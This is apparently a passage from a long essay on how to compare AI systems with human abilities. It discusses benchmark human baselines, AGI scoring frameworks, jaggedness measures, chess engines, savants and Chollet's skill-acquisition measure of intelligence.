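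Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently from the other six. On average, those four put people 2.71 units lower on agentic capabilities and 0.71 units higher on fluid intelligence, which would leave the best models below the average human at puzzles. Both sets of positions fit the scores equally well, so whether AI has passed the average person on fluid intelligence depends on which group of runs one believes. The lab's main forecasts use the six that agree.

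The result for science is firmer but means less than it seems to. The best model scores 94.6 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 81.2 per cent for specialists in the subject. On a set of questions about hazardous chemistry, the figures are 80.9 and 43.3 per cent. However, every model on this axis since 2023 has also scored above the human baselines, including models that nobody would have trusted with a chemist's job. The lab attributes this to breadth of recall. On such a test, a program trained on textbooks from the whole field will outscore a chemist who knows one part of it in depth.

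### The people behind the baselines

A claim that AI has reached "expert level" is only as reliable as the sample of experts behind it. The average-human score on VPCT comes from three volunteers, and the one on SimpleBench, a test of common sense, comes from nine people. On a benchmark of competition maths, the score for skilled generalists comes from one computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics. His result covers problems of every level, while the models' results cover only the hardest level, according to the notes that the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab attached to its first set of scores.

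Some of the human figures are agreement rates or estimates rather than test scores. The lab's figure of 79.6 per cent for committees of experts on finance and law benchmarks is the rate at which the experts agreed with one another. The figure of 89.8 per cent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, is an estimate by the benchmark's creators, based on the 95th percentile of students' results. The lab first attributed this figure to domain experts and later to top high-school performers, so a model that reaches it could be described as matching either group.

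The human score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems, is 35 per cent. About 40 strong undergraduates and specialists, working in teams for four and a half hours with internet access, solved that share between them, and no single person solved as much. A model that scores 36 per cent has beaten the combined result of several teams working under a time limit, which is impressive, but a specialist with a month might have done better.

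A commenter on the lab's first version objected that average humans, generalists and experts are all still employable, so in some sense AI can't have passed them. The lab replied that experts took these tests, under time limits, and did worse than the leading models. The reply is fair as long as the claim covers only short, closed questions. The lab notes that benchmarks leave out ambiguity, social context and work that takes weeks.

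### An average of ten human abilities

The four abilities came from the scores, whereas *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses abilities chosen in advance from research on people. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the hierarchy of human abilities with *g* at the top, and awards up to 10 points for each. A total of 100 counts as AGI.

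| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 does better than GPT-4 on seven abilities and equally well on three, so it ranks higher under any weights that count at least one of those seven. How far it falls short of 100, however, depends on the weights. GPT-5 would score 68 if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics shared half the total weight, but 48 if the three kinds of memory shared half instead.

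The zero for long-term memory storage is a more serious problem for the total. GPT-5 could not remember what a user told it last week, such as the ending of a draft novel, as a person would. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and a zero here would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest part, which is an argument for using the lowest score as the overall score. By the average, GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI, but by the minimum or the geometric mean it is no closer than GPT-4, because both models score zero.

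Neither is a current model, but in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for these two. The framework consists of task descriptions with examples, and anyone can use it to grade a new system by hand. This makes it hard for a developer to train a model on the exact questions, but it also means two careful graders could give the same model different totals.

The human baseline is an ideal adult who has mastered every area on the list and scores 100. A real graduate who has forgotten her calculus would lose two points. Because each ability is capped at 10, the scale can't distinguish a system that matches this adult from one that is better. GPT-5 gets 10 for mathematics whether it barely masters the syllabus or far exceeds it, and a chess engine gets nothing for its chess. The total measures how closely a system covers the abilities of one kind of person,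 which suits a definition of human-level AI but doesn't show how far a machine exceeds a person.

### Performance and generality

Google DeepMind's 2023 Levels of AGI framework rates how well a system performs separately from how many things it does. Performance runs from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, to "superhuman", better than everyone. Generality has only two values, narrow and general. A chess engine is superhuman and narrow, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was emerging and general, and the framework ranks neither above the other. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same company, describes the framework as treating intelligence as continuous and multidimensional, with both performance and generality necessary for AGI.

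José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had already quantified generality in the 2021 work that distinguished *g* within a species from *G* between species. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) explains the idea with a curve showing a system's success rate at each level of difficulty. Two systems can have the same average success rate even if one fails only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest ones. A general system succeeds at nearly everything up to some difficulty and fails beyond it, so its curve drops sharply. A specialist's curve drops early for most tasks and very late for a few.

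The examiner's marks can illustrate this if each mark is a limit, so that a candidate with 6 for chess solves every chess problem up to difficulty 6 and none above it. The average of these limits then measures ability, and generality is 1 divided by their standard deviation.

| | Limits (chess, science, everyday) | Average | Standard deviation | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 10, 0, 0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 0.21 |
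| Language model | 6, 9, 4 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 0.49 |
| Physicist | 5, 7, 9 | 7.0 | 1.6 | 0.61 |

The measure captures what is odd about the engine but doesn't reflect ability, since a toddler with limits of 1, 1 and 1 would be infinitely general. The version of the formula that Dhar and colleagues print even penalises ability, because it measures the spread of the difficulties at which a system succeeds. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 would count as eight times as general as one that solves everything up to difficulty 8, although neither has any gaps.

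Scoring people and machines together requires one scale of difficulty for chess, science and catching a train. Dhar and colleagues tie difficulty to the resources a task requires, but those resources depend on who or what is doing the task. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a person several minutes and a phone almost no time, while most people can recognise a friend in a crowd without effort.

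### The jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, use human scores as the common scale. Jaggedness is the unevenness of an AI system's ability profile relative to the typical human profile. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation:

*z* = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

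They then cut off any value above 3 or below −3, so that one extreme result can't outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of the model's *z* values.

The worked example uses Gemini 2.5 Pro on two tasks. On a 15-question maths competition, people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and the model scored 13.2, so its *z* is (13.2 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles, people averaged 64.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 22.8, and the model scored 41 per cent, so its *z* is (41 − 64.2) / 22.8, or −1.02. The mean of the two *z* values is 0.49, and each lies about 1.50 from it, so *J* is 1.50.

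For Gemini 3 Pro, the next version, the *z* values are 2.29 and 0.47, which gives a *J* of 0.91. It was better at both tasks, and it was less jagged because it had improved more at the puzzles. Morris and colleagues offer these figures to illustrate the method. Two tasks are far too few to describe a model's profile, and both models are now old.

In this example, *J* also depends heavily on the human sample. The people who take the maths competition are unusually good at maths, and Morris and colleagues call them experts, while the puzzle scores come from a more ordinary group. Most ordinary adults would solve few of the competition problems, so the model's *z* for maths would probably hit the limit of 3 if it were compared with them. *J* would then be about 2.0 instead of 1.5, with no change in the model.

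*J* also doesn't fall to zero when a model gets everything right. Full marks on both tests would give *z* values of 2.50 and 1.57, and a *J* of 0.47. The model would still count as slightly jagged, but only because people's scores leave more room at the top of one test than the other.

*J* is a poor measure of narrowness too. Suppose a chess engine has a *z* of 3 for chess and −3 for everything else. Its *J* is 2.4 with five tasks in the profile, 1.8 with ten and 0.6 with a hundred. Adding tasks the engine can't do makes its profile look smoother, because a larger share of its scores are the same. Anyone using the index therefore needs the average *z* as well, which falls from −1.8 with five tasks to −2.94 with a hundred.

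### Profiles without a total

Burnell and colleagues drop the total. They propose ten faculties, of which eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. The list only partly overlaps with that of Hendrycks and colleagues. It doesn't include mathematics as a faculty. It also leaves out speed, which Burnell and colleagues would report separately because it depends on hardware as well as thinking.

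The human baseline is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, the profile gives the percentage of these people that the system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues say that a system that beats the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample and is likely to do well in many real situations.

A system that scores exactly at the human median on each of the ten faculties outperforms half of people on any one faculty, but far fewer on all ten. If people's scores are jointly normal and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, the system outperforms about 9 per cent of people on all ten, and another 9 per cent outperform it on all ten. The remaining 82 per cent are better than the system at some faculties and worse at others. Reaching the median on all ten is therefore a demanding standard, which about ten people in eleven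 would fail.

Burnell and colleagues give profiles only for imaginary systems, because many of the tests don't exist yet. They find large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In March 2026, Google DeepMind announced a public competition to build tests (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*).

Lexin Zhou and colleagues published the ADeLe (AI evaluation with demand levels) method in *Nature* in 2026. They describe the tasks first, then the test-takers. ADeLe has 18 scales for what a task demands, such as attention, reasoning or knowledge of a particular science, and a written guide explains how to rate any question on each one. A model's profile then comes from how its success rate falls as the demand rises.

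The team defends this approach by arguing that other methods make a scale depend on who else took the tests. Factor analysis, for example, finds only abilities on which test-takers differ. Long-term memory storage, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero, would not appear as a factor in a sample of such models, however important it is. The team similarly objects that the ECI's scale shifts as new models and benchmarks enter the data.

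ADeLe also makes predictions that can be tested. The team used the profiles of 15 language models to predict which questions each would get right. They compared pairs of questions, one that GPT-4o (a 2024 model) got right and one it got wrong. In about 88 per cent of pairs, the question it got right had the higher predicted chance of success. On kinds of task that were new to the predictor, the figure was 85 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Accurate predictions support a set of scales better than a plausible list of faculties does, but they don't prove that these 18 scales are the right ones. The team thinks the initial list matters little if the predictions are good.

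The team used the demand ratings to check 14 existing benchmarks, comparing the abilities the designers meant to test with those the questions require. The overlap was 40 per cent at best, and for nine benchmarks it was zero. A ranking of people and models on a "reasoning" test may therefore reflect their knowledge, or their ability to handle long questions, rather than their reasoning.

The scales don't depend on a human population, so in principle they could describe people, animals and machines. But rating what a question demands doesn't measure how well people meet that demand. Somebody would still have to test people on the questions, and the choice of people would matter as much as it does for the other methods.

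The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments, publishes nine separate scales and does not combine them into a total score. They cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition, knowledge and learning, vision, manipulation and robotics. The OECD rates capabilities instead of jobs or tasks because most human tasks involve several capabilities. Each scale has five ordinal levels, and experts use their judgement to assign them.

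The 2025 ratings place the most advanced language models at about level 3 for language. On social interaction, ChatGPT 4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO are both at level 2, for nearly opposite reasons. ChatGPT has a good social memory but no body or sense of identity, while AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is worse at solving social problems. Even with nine separate scales, the problem of comparing unlike abilities remains within each one.

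On the problem-solving scale, even some planning programs with superhuman skill at logistics sit at level 2, because the levels describe the kinds of problem a system can handle, not how well it handles them. By the same rule, a chess engine would rank low however well it played. The top levels are also beyond any person's reach. Level 5 for language includes learning any language on the fly from small amounts of data, and level 5 for social interaction includes unlimited social memory. A machine could therefore outperform every living person in both areas without reaching level 5 in either.

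### Tools and the meaning of a score

A person with a search engine can answer more history questions than the same person without one, so anyone comparing people with machines has to decide which tools each may use. Morris and colleagues compare an AI model without tools to people without tools, and acknowledge that this is a simplification. Hendrycks and colleagues call web search a "capability contortion", a workaround that hides a weakness, like the long context windows that let a model reread a conversation it can't remember. The human scores in the Policy Lab's data come from studies with different rules, only some of which allowed internet use.

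Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't reveal where the model ends and the tools begin, and because people will use the whole system. They concede that this is rather like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator, so they would give the human sample the same tools.

Giving people and AI systems the same access to tools makes the comparison fairer, but it can change what the test measures. If both can search the web, a history quiz tests searching rather than memory. If neither can, the quiz may test the person's memory, but it tests the AI system in a form that nobody uses. An employer deciding whether to give a task to a person or an AI system needs the scores with tools, while a researcher who wants to know whether a model can learn needs the score without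 them.

A test can differ for people and machines even when the rules are identical. A person sees the letters in an exam question, while a language model receives the text as tokens, chunks that are often longer than a letter. Counting how many times a letter occurs in a word is therefore trivial for a person but harder for a model. To handle this difference, Burnell and colleagues require only that a model understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. That makes sense for comprehension, but it leaves open what a spelling mistake shows about a model's intelligence.

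Measurement invariance requires a score to reflect the same ability in the same way in every group. This condition is hardest to meet when a score is used to infer abilities that the test didn't measure. The Policy Lab points out that if a person can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem, we can safely assume she can also answer a common-sense question about where things are or what happened first. Years of observing people support this assumption, but it often fails for AI models. A chemist and a model with equal marks in chemistry may therefore perform very differently on easy questions that the test didn't include.

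## What a specialist feat shows about a person and about a machine

Most people consider a chess grandmaster brilliant, but not a chess engine that could easily beat her, because they infer from her chess that she could probably also learn a language or follow a difficult argument, and they infer nothing of the kind about the engine. Both judgements depend on how closely skill at chess goes with general ability, the first in people and the second in machines.

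### The failed expectation

Early AI researchers expected specialist skill and general intelligence to go together in machines as well as in people. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written one of the first chess programs, suggested that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The guess was sensible because chess players have to recognise patterns, plan, and decide which of many moves deserve attention. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, Newell (1983) later separated the tasks that programs perform, such as playing games or diagnosing diseases, from the functions an intelligent system needs, such as recognition and acquiring knowledge. He wrote that any intellectual endeavour of sufficient scope requires all the functions, and the 1958 suggestion depended on chess having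 that scope.

Douglas Hofstadter made the assumption explicit in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that strong would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

IBM's Deep Blue refuted Hofstadter's prediction. It lost a match to Garry Kasparov in February 1996 after winning the first game, then won the rematch in May 1997, examining some 200 million possibilities a second. After the first match, the computer scientist Ernest Davis recalled the prediction in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and pointed out that Deep Blue could not talk about chess either, let alone poetry. It had no way to tell anyone whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one, or what checkmate is.

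In a 1996 New York Times article, available as The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't, since a player can bypass deep thinking just as one can fly without flapping one's wings. The philosopher John Searle compared the machine to a pocket calculator. Simon disagreed with both. He was willing to call what Deep Blue did thinking, because it discarded useless moves without searching every possibility, as people do. He had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within a decade, and he admitted that he had not foreseen how much it would rely on brute calculation.

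Drew McDermott, another computer scientist, turned Hofstadter's comparison around in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997). He wrote that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. He still considered Deep Blue unintelligent, or at most slightly intelligent, but only because it was so narrow. He didn't count its "blind" search against it, because, he argued, any real explanation of intelligence has to build it from unintelligent steps. A grandmaster may choose her moves by unconsciously comparing the position with 10,000 others she has studied, and a computer that did the same would look just as blind.

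McDermott's reason is the better one. If Deep Blue's method disqualified it from being intelligent, we would need to know how a grandmaster chooses her moves before we could call her intelligent. But people called grandmasters intelligent long before any psychologist had studied how they choose their moves.

Kasparov briefly judged Deep Blue as he would have judged a person. In the first game of their 1996 match, it gave up a pawn for no obvious return, and in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* he called this a wonderful and extremely human move. A person who makes such a sacrifice usually relies on judgement, because the benefit lies too far ahead to calculate. Deep Blue had calculated the sequence up to the point where it won the pawn back, six moves later. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov decided that the machine had been intelligent only in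 the way a programmable alarm clock is. He also thought it was a mistake to treat excellence at chess as a symbol of general intelligence in people.

### What chess skill shows about people

The best-known evidence on Kasparov's side comes from memory experiments that William Chase and Herbert Simon published in 1973. They showed players a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. When the position came from a real game, a master remembered far more of it than weaker players did. When the pieces stood at random, the large advantage disappeared, so the master evidently did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that masters store familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, as single items. If everyone can hold five items for a few seconds, a beginner who stores one piece per item remembers five pieces, and a master who stores four per item remembers twenty.

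Later studies have refined this result but not overturned it. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found that experts keep some advantage even on random material. Chunks can account for this advantage, because a few familiar groups appear by chance. In *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, players' ratings correlated significantly with the size of their largest chunks for positions from games but not for random ones. However, a direct test found no significant difference between the two kinds of position.

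Skill is narrow even within chess. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes an experiment in which players who specialised in certain openings handled positions from those openings better than positions from others, by about one standard deviation in skill. That is enough to make a grandmaster play like an ordinary master. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, one standard deviation is 200 points, so a grandmaster playing an unfamiliar opening should score only about 24 per cent against someone who plays it as well as she plays her own.

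None of this rules out a link with general ability. In 2007 the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two co-authors claimed that IQ and expert performance in chess did not correlate at all. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) tested this claim by pooling 19 studies with 1,779 participants, and found an average correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and four broad abilities. A 2018 correction to the paper lowered the average to 0.22. The correlations remained statistically significant for fluid reasoning and short-term memory, but not for acquired knowledge and processing speed.

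A correlation of 0.22 is real but small. If both scores follow a bell curve, a player who is above average at chess has a 57 per cent chance of being above average in cognitive ability, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. The link also looks weaker at higher levels. In the original analysis, chess skill correlated with fluid reasoning at 0.32 among unranked players and 0.14 among ranked ones. Part of this drop may be an artefact, because the ranked players differed less in skill, and a narrow range of scores lowers any correlation. A standard correction would raise 0.14 only to about 0.19. Age may explain some of the rest, since all the adults had rankings and most of the children did not. Among players rated 2,000 or more, the estimate was slightly negative and too imprecise to rule out zero or a small positive correlation, so Ericsson may still be right about experts.

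These correlations compare chess players only with other chess players. *Checking the academic selection argument* (Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2017) compared players with people who don't play, and found that the players scored about half a standard deviation higher on cognitive tests. With a difference of that size, a random player outscores a random non-player about 64 per cent of the time. *The effect of chess on cognition* found a significant difference on only one of 27 measures, but it compared 19 players with 19 other people. A study that small would detect a difference of half a standard deviation only about a third of the time, so it is weak evidence against the larger analysis.

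Chess might make people cleverer, or clever people might be more likely to take it up and do well. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, looked for the first effect in experiments that taught children chess, music or working-memory exercises. Chess lessons seemed to raise maths scores by 0.38 standard deviations and literacy scores by 0.25. But most of these experiments compared the pupils with children who did nothing special, so the excitement of a new activity could have produced the gain. Only one chess experiment gave the comparison group another activity, and the benefit there was 0.10. The problem is clearer with music lessons, where the benefit was 0.25 compared with children who did nothing special but 0.03 compared with children who did another activity. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by almost half a standard deviation, but had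 little effect on anything else.

Practice at chess produces chess skill and little else. A grandmaster's other abilities mostly come from elsewhere, and she needed many of them to become a grandmaster. She had to read chess books, understand a coach, travel to tournaments and keep working through years of losses. A chess engine's programmers do the equivalent of all this for it. When people assume that a grandmaster can read a timetable, they rely more on knowing that nearly all adults can than on her skill at chess.

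Savants, people who combine a cognitive or developmental disability with an extraordinary skill, show that a person can perform a remarkable feat without having typical abilities in other areas. Some can name the weekday of any date across several centuries. The rule behind this is short. Because 365 days is 52 weeks and one day, a date moves forward one weekday each year, or two if a 29 February falls in between. The calendar repeats every 400 years. Very few people can apply the rule instantly, while a phone needs only a few lines of code to do so. A savant still has far more in common with other people than with the phone. Kim Peek, who inspired the film *Rain Man*, needed his father's help to get dressed, but he could hold a conversation and took questions from audiences across the United States.

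### How far a feat should move an estimate

Suppose that 10 per cent of people have high general ability, and that they are ten times as likely as everyone else to achieve some feat, say 10 per cent against 1 per cent. Out of 1,000 people, 10 of the 100 with high ability would achieve it, and 9 of the other 900. The probability that someone who achieved the feat has high ability is therefore 10/19, or about 53 per cent, up from 10 per cent for a person chosen at random.

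Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after the feat = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the feat given high ability divided by its probability without high ability. Here the odds of high ability start at 1 to 9, and multiplying them by a ratio of 10 gives 10 to 9.

The ratio is close to one for a machine built for the feat, because if its engineers do their job well, it will succeed whether or not it can do anything else. With a ratio of 1.1, the probability would rise only from 10 to 10.9 per cent. Even 10 per cent is far too high for a program that accepts only chess positions, since anyone who reads its code can see that it cannot hold a conversation.

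In 1979, Hofstadter predicted that only a program with general intelligence would beat every human at chess, because he could see no other way to do it. On that view, world-beating chess would be very strong evidence of general intelligence. Deep Blue then reached that level without general intelligence. After that, even an observer who knew nothing about how the next champion program worked had much less reason to credit it with general ability.

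The ratio of ten for people is only an example, but we can roughly estimate the true figure from the chess research. We can do this by assuming that cognitive ability follows a bell curve with the same spread among players and non-players, that players average half a standard deviation higher, and that "high ability" means matching the top tenth of non-players.

| What we know about someone | Probability of high ability | Likelihood ratio |
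|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 1 |
| She plays chess | 22% | 2.5 |
| She is in the top 1% of players, if skill and ability correlate at 0.22 | 42% | 6.5 |
| The same, if they correlate at 0.11 | 31% | 4.1 |

The last row uses the original estimate for fluid reasoning among adults. On these figures, the admiration for grandmasters is somewhat overdone but not baseless, and a good part of it should go to anyone who plays chess at all. Playing accounts for a ratio of 2.5, and reaching the top 1 per cent multiplies that by at most 2.6, or by 1.6 if the lower correlation is right.

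Language models fall somewhere between the grandmaster and the engine. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that human tests such as the bar exam rest on the assumption that the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet. That assumption is part of why a pass is informative about a person, and it is false for a language model. But developers don't build a language model for one exam, and models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so the ratio for a good result should be above one.

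The same essay also claims that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. Given those correlations, this is too strong as a claim about differences between models, but it is fairer as a claim about how one model handles similar questions. When researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems, for example that five of the kiwis somebody had picked were smaller than average, several models did much worse. A person who can solve the original problem might also make a mistake, but few teachers would expect the added detail to make much difference.

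A single failure is ambiguous in the same way as a single success. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no change, yet an image-recognition program mislabels it. Critics have taken this as proof that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that people therefore lack general intelligence. A person who mistook a strawberry for a poodle would worry a doctor, because in people that error usually comes with wider damage, but in a program it may be the only fault. The error still matters if someone relies on the program to recognise strawberries.

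### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can buy it. They can write the solution into the program, as IBM's engineers partly did by hand-tuning how Deep Blue scored a position, or they can supply almost unlimited practice. Either way the machine may end up with great skill and no ability to handle anything new. On Chollet's account, the intelligence behind such a program belongs largely to its engineers. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, the credit for reaching a given level of skill on a task is

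difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

The numerator is large if the final test differs greatly from anything the system has practised. The denominator counts what the system started with and what it has practised since. Chollet then averages the resulting ratio over many tasks.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program, played about 44 million games against itself while learning chess. A person who plays ten games a day for thirty years plays about 110,000. If both started with equal and negligible prior knowledge and reached the same level, the person would earn about 400 times as much credit.

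Prior knowledge makes the comparison difficult. AlphaZero started with the rules and a network set to random values. The human player had already spent years learning to see, count and guess what other people intend, and evolution had prepared her brain to learn such things quickly. Counting this would shrink her advantage, but nobody knows by how much. Chollet defines the quantities by the lengths of computer programs, as Legg and Hutter do, so no computer can calculate them exactly. Even without a number, his distinction explains why a child who learns a new board game in an afternoon can seem cleverer than an engine that would easily beat her at chess.

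People have roughly similar brains and limited time, so someone who gets much further at a specialist skill than others with similar practice probably learns fast. A machine's feat doesn't support the same inference until its developers say how much practice and built-in knowledge went into it.

### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaFold

Melanie Mitchell rejects the idea that a chess computer's intelligence is continuous with a person's. She also rejects the common claim that a program that masters a narrow task is a first step towards general AI. Her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* takes up an old reply from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose brother Stuart compared this claim to crediting the first monkey that climbed a tree with progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey is closer to the moon, but climbing higher trees will never get it there. Mitchell thinks AI is missing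 common sense, the knowledge of everyday life that people use without noticing.

DeepMind's AlphaGo is a good test case because one of its moves looked like a flash of insight. Its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016, was one that professionals would hardly ever play. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play it at about one in 10,000. Some commentators thought it was a mistake, but it helped to win the game. If Lee had played such a move, it would have added to the impression that he had an original mind. DeepMind had first trained AlphaGo on games between strong human players and then had it play against versions of itself, so it could find moves that often lead to a win even though people avoid them. Move 37 is therefore good evidence that AlphaGo had gone beyond imitating people at Go, but it is not evidence about anything other than Go.

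Even within Go, machine skill can have gaps that nobody would expect in a person. KataGo, a later program that learned in much the same way, was stronger than any human player. Yet in 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat it in 14 of 15 games by slowly encircling one of its groups of stones while playing elsewhere on the board. Researchers had found this gap by training another program to look for weaknesses. A professional who could beat Lee Sedol would almost certainly have noticed the encirclement.

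AlphaZero illustrates the difference between a trained system and the method that trained it. DeepMind applied the same learning method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, giving it only the rules of each game. The resulting systems surpassed the leading programs in all three games, and in chess this took about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. But DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game. The network that plays chess cannot play Go, and it is about as narrow as Deep Blue. The learning method is broader, because engineers didn't have to redesign it for each game.

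AlphaZero's results are stronger evidence of generality in the method than in the network. Success at one game might reflect design choices that suit only that game, but success at three with hardly any changes is less likely unless the method works more widely. The three games still have a lot in common. Two players take turns, both can see everything, and the rules determine exactly who has won. Searle said in 1996 that chess is unlike football or war in this respect, and Kasparov made a similar point about poker, which involves hidden cards and bluffing. In 2024 Google DeepMind extended the method to some mathematics by combining it with a language model in AlphaProof, which writes proofs that a computer can check. The check gives a clear verdict, as winning does in a game. AlphaZero's results don't show that the method would learn to comfort a friend or run a meeting, where no rule defines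 success.

In a 2020 competition, the second version of AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. No person can do this by looking at a protein's sequence of amino acids, so there is no human likelihood ratio to apply to AlphaFold. A biologist who determines a shape in the laboratory shows patience, manual skill and the ability to rescue a failed experiment. AlphaFold predicts shapes without any of these, having learned from well over 100,000 shapes that biologists had already worked out.

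AlphaFold's method is part general and part specialised. Like a language model, it is trained by adjusting a large network in small steps to reduce its errors, and the two use related types of network. But AlphaFold's designers also built in knowledge about geometry and about comparing related proteins from different species. That knowledge would be useless for chess. In Chollet's terms, some of AlphaFold's skill comes from prior knowledge.

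These cases support Mitchell about trained systems. Nobody turned Deep Blue or AlphaZero's chess network into a chatbot by teaching it more games. The monkey comparison works less well for learning methods, because engineers can reuse a method in a new project, as they did when they moved from Go to chess and then to proofs. How impressive the original feat looked is a poor guide to whether a method will transfer, and a better one is how much the engineers had to change for a new task and how different that task was.

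### Savant systems

The philosopher Susan Schneider proposes the term "savant systems" for AI that far exceeds people in some areas and falls far below them in others. She applies it to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can still fail at counting. To match the behaviour of a normal human, a chatbot would have to be "dumbed down" in some areas and improved in others. She warns that people waiting for such a match as a sign that superintelligence is near may never see one.

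The category of savant systems is useful, but its boundaries are unclear. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe a savant system as one with some abilities below the normal human standard and at least one above it. A pocket calculator fits that description. They also say savant systems are more general than typical narrow AI. That would exclude the calculator, but it again leaves open how general a system has to be and who decides which tasks count.

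"Savant syndrome" replaced the older term "idiot savant", and many autistic people dislike both terms because others have so often stereotyped them as savants. There is some evidence that savant skills are more common among autistic people than in the general population, but most autistic people don't have them, and some people described as savants are not autistic. Joseph Straus, a music theorist who writes about disability, recommends treating such skills as part of normal human variation rather than as medical curiosities that people have in spite of a defect.

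Chilson and Schwitzgebel believe that human savants and savant systems both challenge the assumption that great ability in one area tends to come with great ability in others. The human cases are a weaker challenge than Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest, because a few hundred remarkable people would barely change the correlations between abilities among millions. Calling a machine a "savant" may also make it seem more familiar than it is. People will probably imagine someone like Peek, who had a body, a childhood and a father to look after him, and will credit the machine with ordinary abilities that nobody has tested.

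Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the term "strange intelligence", which they contrast with the "familiar intelligence" of typical humans. They admit that the term is centred on people, since it defines strangeness by how little something resembles us. Strangeness therefore comes in degrees. An octopus is stranger to us than a dog, and an AI system is stranger than either. An intelligence can also be strange inwardly or outwardly. AlphaZero's chess is outwardly familiar enough for grandmasters to study and copy its moves, but it is inwardly strange because AlphaZero learned by playing 44 million games against itself, as no grandmaster has.

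## Scientific and creative genius as a yardstick for AI

People who build language models prefer to compare them with Nobel Prize winners, and rarely with savants. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, described a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would consist of copies of a single model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and writing. The computers that trained the model could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

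In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asked readers to imagine powerful AI as 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He thought such AI might be one or two years away, or considerably further.

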